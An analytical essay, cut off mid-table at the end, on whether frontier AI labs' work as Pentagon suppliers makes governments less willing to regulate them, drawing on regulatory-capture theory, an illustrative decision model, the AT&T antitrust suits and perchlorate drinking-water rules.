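# Whether frontier AI labs' role as defense suppliers weakens governments' willingness to regulate them

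## The claim, the opposing view and how to test them

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them supply the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help it build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). By October 2026 the armed forces were rushing to adopt AI for recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence and choosing targets, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

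Governments also write safety rules for such companies, or think about writing them. A safety rule is a binding public requirement meant to limit harm from a product, for instance a duty to test a model before release or to report an accident. (Labs set limits of their own on what customers may do with a model. Those are usage restrictions, and they bind the customer rather than the lab.)

A government can be both a lab's customer and its regulator, usually through different offices. The buyer is an agency that uses the product, such as the Pentagon or an intelligence service. The regulator is whichever part of government makes or enforces rules for the supplier, and it may never have bought anything from a lab. Some critics think buying from labs weakens regulation, while others think closer ties give the government more power over the labs.

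### The claim and who makes it

Critics argue that governments become less willing to regulate a lab as they come to depend on it. First, the military builds the lab's model into its daily work. After a while, it cannot replace the lab quickly without losing a capability it needs, a condition known as supplier dependence. Officials then expect that a strict safety rule, or a heavy penalty for breaking one, would slow the supplier down or drive it away, so they oppose the rule, weaken it, or don't enforce it.

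Toh and Mullins argue for the early steps. During the Second World War, they write, government planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons. By the end of the 1970s the government had begun to hand technology development to private firms, and it shed much of its own ability to build and maintain what it used. AI is the latest stage of that shift. The military mostly rents access to commercial models, so it has limited means to control or oversee them. One example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that US forces use in targeting. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the data analytics company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

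That is good evidence of dependence, but not yet evidence about safety rules. Toh and Mullins worry about who controls the conduct of war, and they propose that the government rebuild its own technical capacity.

Other sources address the step from dependence to leniency. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes governments as deeply dependent on the infrastructure of large technology companies. It also cites earlier research on partnerships that began as help with public digital systems and left the companies in a position to capture the agencies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an academic critique from 2025, argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat choices with several legitimate answers as questions of national survival, and the case against regulation becomes very hard to resist. In 2025, the AI Now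 Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, traced the idea of government as the AI industry's enabler to the end of President Biden's term and found it at the centre of President Trump's policy. It also noted that Google planned to tell an antitrust court that breaking up the company would harm national security.

Much of this evidence, however, does not depend on labs having defense contracts. A lab that had never sold anything to the Pentagon could still tell Congress that regulation would let China win the AI race, and Congress might well believe it. To support the narrower claim about suppliers, a critic has to show that the supply relationship itself changed a government's willingness to regulate.

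### The case that closer ties help the state

A large customer has leverage over a company's conduct. It can refuse to renew a contract, write safety terms into the next one, or ask to inspect the product before paying. Even AI Now, a critic of the industry, counts Biden's executive order on AI and a related White House budget office memo among the few bright spots of federal policy, because they attached accountability to the AI that the government uses and buys. But this kind of leverage lasts only about as long as the administration that wants it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

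Working with AI companies also teaches governments about the models. Officials who write AI rules know far less about them than the companies do. In their 2024 study of industry influence, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that some industry participation in policy is inevitable and even desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of the technology. An agency that runs a model every day should learn where it fails, but that knowledge may not reach regulators.

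A more ambitious version of this view is called "soft nationalization". Forecasters who use the term expect Washington to tighten its control over frontier labs gradually as the security stakes rise, probably without taking ownership of them. The possible steps start with ordinary contracts and joint research. Stronger ones include compulsory reports on large training runs, licences for customers, government seats on company boards, and officials stationed inside the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at reactors. If these forecasters are right, a defense contract is an early step toward more public control, and military interest pushes the government to go further.

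However, a government can gain control over labs without imposing safety rules. The same forecasters doubt that Washington would slow AI development unless rivals such as China agreed to slow down too. A government could place an official in every lab and use those officials to speed up the work. The optimists therefore need evidence that the state has gained power over a lab and that it used that power to limit harm.

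### What counts as capture

Critics often describe the whole problem as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules or their enforcement towards its own interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI and finds the risk higher where technology changes fast, where companies know much more than their regulators, and where a few firms hold most of the resources.

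Stigler had in mind rules that established firms want, such as licences that keep competitors out. The worry about defense suppliers is nearly the reverse, because the supplier gains from a weak rule or none. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation or its enforcement weaker than was intended in law or than would best serve the public interest.

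Carpenter and Moss also think that people diagnose capture much too easily. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so Stigler's method of inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it will nearly always find a winner. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it is only evidence that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected them to.

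Instead of such hints, Carpenter and Moss ask for three things. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest specifically enough that someone could show the definition is wrong. They should show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Evidence of motive alone is not enough. In the American record, Carpenter and Moss can name one case that comes close to meeting this standard, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding.

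The first requirement is especially hard to apply to military suppliers, because military capability is itself a public good. A Pentagon official who opposes a safety rule because it would deprive soldiers of a useful tool may be serving what he sees as the public interest, but he may be wrong about what that interest is. Judging whether he is right requires an estimate of the harm the rule would have prevented, and there is no agreed estimate for frontier AI.

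The requirement that the firm act deliberately matters even more, because a government that depends on a supplier can hold back from regulating it without any contact from the supplier. An official might read a draft penalty, remember how long it took to get the company's model onto classified networks, and shelve the draft without anyone having lobbied her. This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, and Wei and colleagues also exclude policy failures in which companies had no involvement. Self-restraint is a better name for it, although the public still ends up without the rule.

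Threats are a borderline case between capture and self-restraint. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs off because it fears political or legal retaliation by the industry. A lab that hints it might walk away from a contract has acted, which can support a charge of capture, whereas an official who worries that a lab could leave when it has done nothing to suggest it will is showing self-restraint. The two can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. Lobbying disclosure and limits on officials' later employment don't help an agency whose problem is that it has only one supplier.

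One way the Pentagon's needs could sway a regulator that buys nothing from the lab is through lobbying inside the government. *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (Freeman and DeShazo, 2005) deals with agencies that lobby other agencies, and Marisman (2012) reports that Freeman and DeShazo want Congress to encourage the practice. When the Pentagon writes to another department against a proposed rule, it may be supplying facts about military costs that the department would otherwise have missed. The letter shows that the Pentagon tried to influence the rule, but one still has to find out whether the regulator weighed the letter or simply gave way.

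Defense suppliers may also influence regulation through Congress. *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (Adams, 1981) described an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Pentagon and defense contractors. It examined the political influence of eight leading contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop, through channels such as Washington offices, campaign contributions, the hiring of government personnel and seats on federal advisory committees. Each member of the triangle has something the others want, such as weapons, orders, or money and jobs for a home district. A safety regulator is outside the triangle but gets its budget and legal powers from Congress, so a contractor with allies there could weaken the regulator without dealing with it directly.

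### What studies of AI capture have counted

Researchers have begun to study capture in AI policy, and two studies are useful for both what they count and what they omit.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and researchers, six with people at US civil society groups, and four with people at think tanks in the European Union and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee looked at a table of ways industry can influence policy and picked those that mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or shaping what officials regard as the problem, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management in nine. Social or intellectual status and influence through the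 media came up in seven each.

The interviewees mostly feared weak rules or none. Most of them did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which suggests that it would be hard to agree on Carpenter and Moss's first requirement.

National security appears in the interviews as a talking point. One expert described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race with China. Another described the argument that AI developers' role is too important for government to interfere with. Wei and colleagues left private threats against officials, which would include a supplier's threat to pull out, out of the discussion as less relevant to the United States. That was a reasonable choice in early 2024, but it means the study offers little on the mechanism that matters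 most for defense suppliers.

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from direct influence on policy to evasion of the law, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification in the coverage was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest.

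There are three reasons to treat these totals with caution. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles their lists had no mechanisms in common until they discussed their differences. The Reuters sample ends four months before the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts. Birhane and colleagues also say their results cannot show whether the mechanisms they counted affected regulation.

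One of their disagreements concerned an article that described a partnership between Mistral, a French AI company, and Helsing, a German defense start-up, as an attempt by Mistral to build stronger ties with the German government. One researcher labelled this economic coercion of government and the other did not. The team decided to reserve the label for explicit threats and dropped the annotation. That was a sensible way to keep the count consistent, but it excludes dependence that involves no threats. Neither study measures how defense contracts affect a government's willingness to regulate.

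### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show when dependence should matter and when it shouldn't. Suppose an agency has to decide whether to back a safety rule. Let H be the harm that the rule would avoid, s the chance that the supplier slows its work or withdraws because of the rule, V the value of the capability it supplies, and r the share of that capability which rival suppliers could replace. The agency backs the rule if

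H > s × V × (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the loss that the agency expects to suffer from the rule. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | H | s | V | r | Expected loss | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier hard to replace | 100 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 160 | Opposes the rule |
| Supplier easy to replace | 100 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 40 | Backs the rule |
| Hard to replace, but a mild rule | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 40 | Backs the rule |
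| Easy to replace, but the agency counts only a fifth of the harm | 20 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 40 | Opposes the rule |

With the first set of numbers, the decision flips at r = 0.5, where the expected loss equals the harm avoided. The top two rows have the same rule and differ only in the supply of alternatives.

As the mild rule shows, only some regulations can test the claim. If a rule places little burden on a lab, the lab has no reason to leave over it, and even an agency that depends heavily on the lab can support it. Passing a modest disclosure law therefore does not show that a government is free of its suppliers' influence.

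In the last row, the problem is the Pentagon's narrow view of harm. It bears the full loss if a supplier leaves, while much of the harm from an unsafe product may fall on people outside the military. It can therefore oppose a rule that would be good for the country as a whole, even when decent alternatives are available. The outcome then depends on who in the government has the final say.

Officials have to guess at s, and a supplier gains if they guess high. Experience gives limited guidance. Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme, in 2018 because thousands of its employees protested, not because of a safety rule. Palantir soon took over the contract, so Google turned out to be fairly easy to replace.

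The optimists' argument fits into the same inequality. An agency that relies on a model suffers directly when the model fails, so H may grow with dependence. If the harm avoided in the top row were 200 instead of 100, the agency would back the rule despite an expected loss of 160. Dependence can therefore increase or reduce an agency's support for a rule, and only evidence about actual decisions can show which effect is stronger.

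The supplier also makes a calculation, and complies if it would lose more by refusing. If compliance would cost the company 50 and the government's contract is worth 10 to it, the threat to cancel the contract will not be enough. If the government can also endanger 100 worth of the company's other business, the company will give in. The US government can, for example, threaten business beyond a single contract with a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which bars or limits the product's use in federal work. The Trump administration applied this designation to Anthropic in February 2026 in a dispute over usage restrictions.

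### How much each side depends on the other

The 2025 defense contracts are small relative to a frontier lab's revenue. Suppose OpenAI takes in roughly $50 billion a year. Its contract would have come to 0.4% of that even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million ceiling in a single year. This leaves out whatever OpenAI earns from later military deals. By contrast, Lockheed Martin, a traditional weapons maker, has for years drawn around 70% of its sales from the US government.

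Lockheed could hardly survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but losing this contract would barely affect OpenAI. Threatening to cancel therefore gives the government little leverage over a frontier lab unless it can add something to the threat. A company that loses little by leaving can also credibly threaten to leave, so s in the example is higher.

Contract values are a poor guide to how much the Pentagon depends on a lab, because a cheap product can be very hard to remove once people have built their work around it. The Pentagon raised r, at least on paper, by choosing four suppliers at once. In practice, a rival's model is a substitute only after the military has cleared it for classified networks and connected it to the systems that people use. In October 2026, eight months after the administration blacklisted Anthropic, Toh and Mullins still could not tell whether the Pentagon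 had found an adequate replacement for its models.

The closest precedents are probably companies that had large civilian businesses but were hard for the military to do without, rather than pure weapons makers.

### Four questions for each case

A case that seems to show a captured or intimidated government often looks different once we ask exactly who was dependent and what was at stake. Four questions help clarify such cases.

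1. **Who depended on whom?** "The government" is too vague an answer. One needs to know which agency used the product, how quickly it could have switched, and how much of the supplier's business was at risk in return.
2. **What rule or penalty was at stake?** A costly rule tests the claim much better than a cheap one, and a dispute over the terms of a contract may not involve a safety rule at all.
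3. **What did the government do?** The buying agency may have opposed a rule that the regulator went on to adopt. A regulator may also announce a penalty and then waive it, so the outcome counts for more than the announcement.
4. **What else could explain it?** The main rival explanations are competition with China, an ideological dislike of regulation, political money and personal feuds, any of which could make a government lenient or harsh toward a lab that had never sold it anything.

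## When the Pentagon opposed other agencies: the Bell System and perchlorate

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) is probably the closest older parallel to a frontier lab with military customers. It made its money from ordinary telephone users, but the armed forces could hardly do without it. The Justice Department sued to break it up in 1949 and again in 1974, and both times the Pentagon sided with the company against the Justice Department. AT&T remained almost intact after the first suit but had to give up 22 local telephone companies as a result of the second.

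Antitrust law protects competition, and its remedies can break up a supplier, which a safety rule requiring a lab to test a model or report an accident would not do. The Pentagon might therefore fight a breakup but accept a safety rule with little resistance. The Bell cases are still useful because Congress and a federal judge obtained letters, drafts and testimony that agencies normally keep private. A long dispute over perchlorate, a rocket-fuel chemical that gets into drinking water, is more relevant because it concerns a health rule.

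### The suit of 1949

AT&T headed a group of companies called the Bell System. Its local companies ran the telephone exchanges, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. The local companies had exclusive supply contracts with Western Electric, so other manufacturers had few customers. In January 1949 the Justice Department asked a federal court to make AT&T give up Western Electric and to split that company into three. The department also wanted AT&T to put its purchases out to bid and to license its patents to anyone who applied. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title misnames Western Electric), the suit was largely the work of one official, Holmes Baldridge, who had been chief counsel to a federal investigation in the 1930s and resented that nothing had come of it.

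AT&T was meanwhile becoming a major defense supplier. It built missiles, and it was about to win a large contract for SAGE, a computer network for air defense. It also managed Sandia, the laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons. President Truman had asked AT&T to take over Sandia in May 1949, four months after his Justice Department sued the company.

A House antitrust subcommittee later investigated how the case ended, and Judge Harold Greene, who presided over the second suit, recounted its findings in an August 1982 opinion, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended until the fighting stopped. AT&T's lawyers were telling the attorney general that trial preparations would pull key people off defense projects, and in March Lovett wrote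 to him to request a postponement. The subcommittee found that neither Lovett nor anyone else in his department had looked into whether a trial would slow the war effort. The attorney general refused, but the Pentagon kept asking for the rest of the year.

AT&T renewed its effort to end the antitrust case when President Eisenhower took office in 1953. That June its general counsel, T. B. Price, talked with the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, during a judicial conference at a West Virginia resort. According to Price, Brownell said the government should find a way to "get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T could choose a few practices to give up without much harm to its business.

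Soon afterwards the Pentagon asked AT&T to explain why the Defense Department should want the lawsuit to end. AT&T replied with a memorandum written as though it came from the Pentagon. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a letter to Brownell that was identical to the memorandum apart from two minor changes. Wilson warned in the letter that taking Western Electric away from AT&T would break up the organisation on which critical defense projects depended.

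Carpenter and Moss ask for proof that an industry acted deliberately, and a letter that the company ghostwrote for a cabinet secretary is about the strongest proof one could expect. It is much harder to show that the letter changed the outcome. About two weeks before Wilson's letter arrived, Brownell had told Price that he wanted to be rid of the case, though he may already have heard the argument, because AT&T had been meeting defense officials since the start of the year. Brownell's antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 open cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. The new administration was also friendlier to business than Truman's.

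The Pentagon had also asked for relief for AT&T in 1952, during a war, when it presumably needed the company at least as much, and was refused. By the time of the settlement, there was a new president and a new attorney general, but the military's dependence on AT&T had not changed. Pentagon support probably gave Brownell a respectable reason to do what he already wanted. Greene's later judgment that the settlement rested at least partly on defense considerations seems about right.

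The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone service, also helped AT&T. In late 1955 the Justice Department asked the FCC whether AT&T needed to give up Western Electric, and AT&T promptly lobbied each commissioner. In a draft reply, Bernard Strassburg, a staff lawyer, admitted that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as they would be in a competitive market. He also pointed out that the commission's powers depended on its resources, and implied that these were too small. The commissioners cut both passages and told the Justice Department that they did not regard a separation as essential. Because the FCC did not depend on AT&T for defense, its support for the company makes it harder to attribute the outcome to the supply relationship.

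### What the 1956 settlement required

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The judge approved it at a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. AT&T kept Western Electric, and the government got none of the structural changes it had sued for.

The decree did limit AT&T to regulated communications and Western Electric to making equipment for the Bell System or the government. *The AT&T Case* (Kauper 2009) confirms that government work was exempt from the ban on new lines of business. The settlement thus kept AT&T out of commercial computing but did not restrict its military business.

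AT&T also had to license its patents. Greene mentions appropriate royalties, while economists who have studied the decree describe the licences as free. These accounts seem to differ because the decree made existing patents free but allowed reasonable royalties on later ones. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported at the time that a company wanting the free patents had to license its own to AT&T in return, for a reasonable fee.

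This turned out to be the most valuable part of the deal, though not for the telephone business. *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts 7,820 patents that the decree opened up, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. It measures follow-on innovation by how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, and the 2020 version compares Bell's patents with matched patents from firms the decree did not affect. Citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total, in the first five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

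Almost all of it came from outside telecommunications. About 58% of Bell's patents had their main use in other industries, where Bell did not compete, partly because of the company's work during the Second World War. A start-up in those industries could build a business on a free patent. In the telephone industry, the local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival with the technology still had nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that licensing did not open the market the suit was about.

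Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1972 to 1976, goes further and calls the decree profoundly anticompetitive, mainly because it kept AT&T out of computers. His view is hard to reconcile with the patent evidence. Newcomers did so well in other industries in large part because Bell was absent from them, and the ban helped keep it out. Either way, nobody designed the settlement to produce a wave of start-ups, and the Pentagon deserves no particular credit for them.

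The terms do suggest which remedies a dependent buyer will fight. Wilson wrote his letter to save Western Electric. AT&T could license thousands of patents without endangering missile work, and its licensing policy was already fairly liberal. This fits the worked example above, in which even an agency with a hard-to-replace supplier can accept a mild rule. The Justice Department therefore got the concessions that affected the military least, but not the one it had mainly sued for.

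### The Pentagon's 1981 study

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, on Kauper's recommendation. By then new companies were trying to sell telephone equipment and long-distance service, and the department accused AT&T of shutting them out. MCI, for example, could carry calls between cities by microwave, but it could not reach most customers unless AT&T's local companies connected it. The government asked the court to separate AT&T from both Western Electric and the local companies.

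The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. On February 21 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the attorney general that command and control of strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network, and that no other network in the country could do the job. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), by an Army communications officer who shared many of the Pentagon's worries, quotes the letter at length. At first Weinberger asked only that the Justice Department not accept a breakup that would disrupt facilities essential to defense. He soon told a Senate committee that he wanted the suit dismissed, and in April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, put that in writing.

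The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's long-distance networks, then prepared a study to support this position, completing it by June 30. The agency predicted that a breakup would have a "serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on its telephone network. With a single company handling planning, maintenance and repairs, the military could get help quickly in an emergency, and the agency did not believe that contracts with several companies could replace this arrangement. It also accused the Justice Department of making no serious attempt to address national security.

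In August AT&T's lawyers surprised the court by offering the study as evidence for the defense.

Under the rules of evidence, one side in a lawsuit may use the other side's own statements against it as admissions. Greene had earlier ruled that the plaintiff was the entire United States government, not just the Justice Department. AT&T's lawyers therefore argued that the Pentagon was part of the plaintiff, and that its study amounted to an admission by the government that its own lawsuit would harm the country.

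Greene held a hearing on the study on August 13 and ruled a week later, in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981). He first considered who had really written it, because a company cannot write a document and then present it as its opponent's admission.

He found that AT&T had contributed a great deal to the study, though it had not drafted it. At the Pentagon's request, its employees had offered ideas in at least three meetings and handed over a box of materials. They supplied technical details about running the network and opinions on what would happen under various breakup plans. They were well satisfied with the draft when they reviewed it, and parts of the finished study closely resembled what they had provided.

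Greene concluded that the Pentagon had relied "almost entirely" on AT&T for the study's technical portions. Without those portions, the study was little more than a series of opinions that contradicted the Justice Department's. Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency seemed to have the skills to check the company's data, and the one person who claimed to have them was a lawyer. More senior officials also made no substantial effort to check the data before the study went to the defense secretary and the president.

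The witnesses did not help the Pentagon's case. The agency's general counsel, John Whealan, testified that the agency previously had "no information on the Bell System network planning" and that no federal agency had understood the network until AT&T helped with this analysis. His assistant, J. Randolph MacPherson, testified that AT&T's briefings had added very little to his understanding. AT&T played down its contribution when arguing about who had written the study, but called the study a significant piece of work when arguing about how much it should count.

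Greene wrote that he would have had little hesitation in refusing to treat the study as a government admission if there had been nothing more to it. But most of it consisted of the Pentagon's opinion that a breakup would harm national security, and everyone agreed that the Pentagon had long held this opinion, apparently since at least 1956. It would have expressed the same views in 1981 "with or without the supporting material provided by AT&T". He therefore admitted the study as evidence, but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

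That finding weakens the study as an example of a company dictating the Pentagon's position, because AT&T supplied the technical support for a conclusion that officials had already reached. But a belief that dates to the 1950s is weak evidence of independent judgment. In 1952 Lovett had asked for a delay without checking whether the military needed one, and in 1953 Wilson had signed a draft written by AT&T. Pentagon officials may have come to hold the view sincerely after repeating it for decades, but AT&T had helped them form it from early on.

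Greene cleared AT&T of wrongdoing over the study because the Pentagon had asked for its help, and it was entitled to help and to press its case. But he told the company to stop hinting that the Justice Department's lawyers did not speak for their client. He was harsher about the defense lawyers. Asked to study an issue in a pending lawsuit, they had gone straight to the government's opponent. The only other private body they approached was a telephone association that was largely on AT&T's side, and they approached no company that favoured a breakup. AT&T was the only private company they let comment on the draft, and they sent it one of the 44 finished copies about a week before the Justice Department got one. They apparently did not warn readers that nobody had verified the technical sections. When AT&T's lawyers asked to use the study in court, Whealan promptly agreed, although he knew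 that the Justice Department represented the government.

The Pentagon's general counsel, William H. Taft IV, would not defend the practice of giving AT&T this special access. Greene did not decide whether any single act was improper, but he wrote that together the acts amounted to direct cooperation with a defendant on the subject of the government's suit against it. If agencies did this often, it would no longer be fair to treat the government as a single plaintiff. But he thought the episode was an aberration and left his earlier ruling in place.

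The most useful lesson here is that officials can rely on a product without learning how it works, which weakens one argument for closer ties between labs and governments. The military had relied on AT&T's network for decades, but according to its own agency's lawyer, it had no information about how the company planned that network. When the Justice Department started its investigation, Kauper recalls, it struggled to find outside economists because so many of them had ties to Bell Laboratories. FCC officials told him that the only people who fully understood AT&T worked for the company. A customer who gets good service has little reason to learn how the network runs, and the same could easily be true of an agency that rents access to a model.

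### How the breakup went ahead

Most of the cabinet sided with Weinberger, but William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, had publicly supported the case before he took office and did not change his mind. When reporters asked him about the Pentagon's objections in April, he promised to take them seriously but said he did not "intend to fold up my tent and go away". He had apparently not heard of Weinberger's February letter. When the case ended nine months later, Time quoted his earlier vow to "litigate it to the eyeballs".

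The White House set up a cabinet-level task force that included the defense and commerce departments but left out the Justice Department. The task force recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. Military dependence was not the only reason officials supported AT&T. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought that Congress, not a court, should set telecommunications policy, and his officials believed that the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts.

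Sources disagree about Attorney General William French Smith's role. In the Federal Judicial Center's account, he backed Baxter, mainly because other departments were intruding on his department. Kauper and Bolling both write that he had withdrawn from the case, which Bolling attributes to past links with AT&T. Kauper thinks Smith would probably have dismissed the suit if he had been free to act. Baxter made the decision in both versions, and if Kauper is right, it was partly luck that it fell to someone so hard to sway.

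Reagan could still have overruled him. Kauper, drawing on his own memory and on conversations with Baxter, believes that almost the whole cabinet wanted the case dismissed, and most likely the president did too. But James Baker, the White House chief of staff, worried about how it would look if a president ended a lawsuit against the largest company in the world. Watergate was only a few years past, and Greene had made clear his irritation at what he saw as meddling by the administration. On September 11, before he had heard all of AT&T's defense, Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed the Bell System had violated antitrust law in a number of ways. If Reagan had ordered the suit dropped after that, he would have been rescuing a company that a judge had just found to be in serious legal trouble.

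AT&T's executives now expected to lose, and they had little hope of help from Congress. The Senate had passed a bill they liked, but a House subcommittee chairman stood in its way. On January 8, 1982, the company agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which Bolling puts at three-quarters of its assets. In return, it kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories and was freed from the 1956 limits on its business, so it could sell computers. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984.

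The Pentagon did gain something from the settlement, which required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. In April 1982 the Pentagon complained that this new body had no guaranteed staff, money or authority. The Justice Department gave the matter about a third of a page in a 142-page response. Greene was more sympathetic. He called the concerns legitimate and undertook to check AT&T's reorganisation plan with them in mind. Weinberger had failed to stop the breakup, but his department was heard on how to carry it out, which is arguably the role that Freeman and DeShazo want for an agency that lobbies other agencies.

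AT&T also kept Western Electric, the company that Wilson had tried to save in 1953, but this was not a late victory for the Pentagon. Weinberger's main concern in 1981 was a unified telephone network, and the settlement split it up. AT&T's managers wanted Western Electric because they thought their future lay in equipment and research. Baxter was most worried that AT&T would use profits from its regulated local service to subsidise its other businesses, and separating the local companies dealt with that.

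The military depended heavily on AT&T in both rounds, and the Pentagon made much the same argument each time. The rounds differed in who had the power to decide and how openly they had to do it. In the 1950s an attorney general who wanted to settle negotiated in private, and a judge signed the result after a short hearing. By 1982 Baxter wanted to win, the evidence had come out at trial, and the Tunney Act now required courts to check that antitrust settlements served the public interest. Members of Congress had cited the 1956 decree among their reasons for passing the act. The Justice Department and AT&T tried to get around it by filing their agreement as a change to the old decree in New Jersey. Greene called their reasoning disingenuous and invited public comments. He received more than 600.

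These cases show that a buying agency can be well connected and sincerely worried, object loudly, and still lose to an official who does not answer to it. Dependence can still be harmful. AT&T's customers waited from 1949 until 1984 for a breakup, and the Pentagon helped delay it for part of that time.

### Perchlorate

Perchlorate is a salt that helps fuel burn. Manufacturers use it in solid rocket propellants, munitions, fireworks, airbags and flares (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Proposes Drinking Water Standard for Perchlorate*, 2026). It dissolves easily and travels a long way in groundwater. In the body it can interfere with the thyroid's uptake of iodine, which worries doctors most for pregnant women, infants and people with thyroid conditions (WaterWorld, *EPA Proposes First National Drinking Water Standard for Perchlorate*). Much of the known contamination in the United States comes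 from military bases and from plants where companies made rocket fuel or rocket motors.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water. In a 2002 draft assessment, its scientists proposed a safe daily dose of 0.00003 milligrams of perchlorate per kilogram of body weight. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres of water a day, the sum is

0.00003 × 70 ÷ 2 = 0.00105 milligrams per litre

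or about 1 part per billion (ppb). Many contaminated wells held far more than that.

The Pentagon and its contractors attacked the draft, particularly its reliance on brain measurements in young rats, whose thyroids respond differently from people's. They argued that water was safe at much higher concentrations, around 200 ppb. In 2003 the EPA, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and NASA jointly sent the question to the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

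The Academies' committee reported in January 2005. It agreed that rats were a poor guide to the human dose and relied instead on an experiment in which 37 healthy volunteers took perchlorate for two weeks. Perchlorate makers and users helped pay for that experiment. The researchers found no significant effect on iodine uptake at 0.007 milligrams per kilogram a day. The committee divided this dose by ten to protect more sensitive people, especially the fetuses of women with thyroid trouble or too little iodine, and arrived at 0.0007. The same calculation as before gives 24.5 ppb, and the EPA adopted that figure within weeks.

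The number had risen more than twentyfold after the military objected, which looks bad, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, accused the White House and the Pentagon of trying to influence the committee. But the committee had a defensible scientific reason for setting the rat data aside, and its figure was about eight times stricter than the 200 ppb the Pentagon's side had proposed. The objectors may have been both self-interested and partly right.

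Federal policy then went back and forth for two decades. In October 2008 the EPA announced a preliminary decision not to set a national limit, saying that too few water systems had enough perchlorate for a limit to make much difference. It issued a non-binding advisory level of 15 ppb, which allowed for the perchlorate people also get from food. In February 2011, under a new administration, the agency reversed itself and decided that a limit was needed. It missed the legal deadline for proposing one, and NRDC took it to court. In 2019 it proposed a limit of 56 ppb, while inviting comments on 18 ppb, 90 ppb and no limit at all. It withdrew the proposal in July 2020, citing low occurrence and high compliance costs. The Biden administration reviewed the withdrawal in 2022 and let it stand. A federal appeals court overturned it in May 2023 because the law did not allow the EPA to take back its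 decision to regulate.

Massachusetts and California had already set their own limits. Massachusetts, where perchlorate had been found in groundwater near a military training site on Cape Cod, set an enforceable limit of 2 ppb in 2006. California, where wells near several rocket plants were contaminated, followed with one of 6 ppb in 2007.

| Year | Body | Parts per billion | What the figure was |
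|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | EPA | 1 | Draft estimate of a safe level |
| 2005 | EPA | 24.5 | Safe level after the National Academies review |
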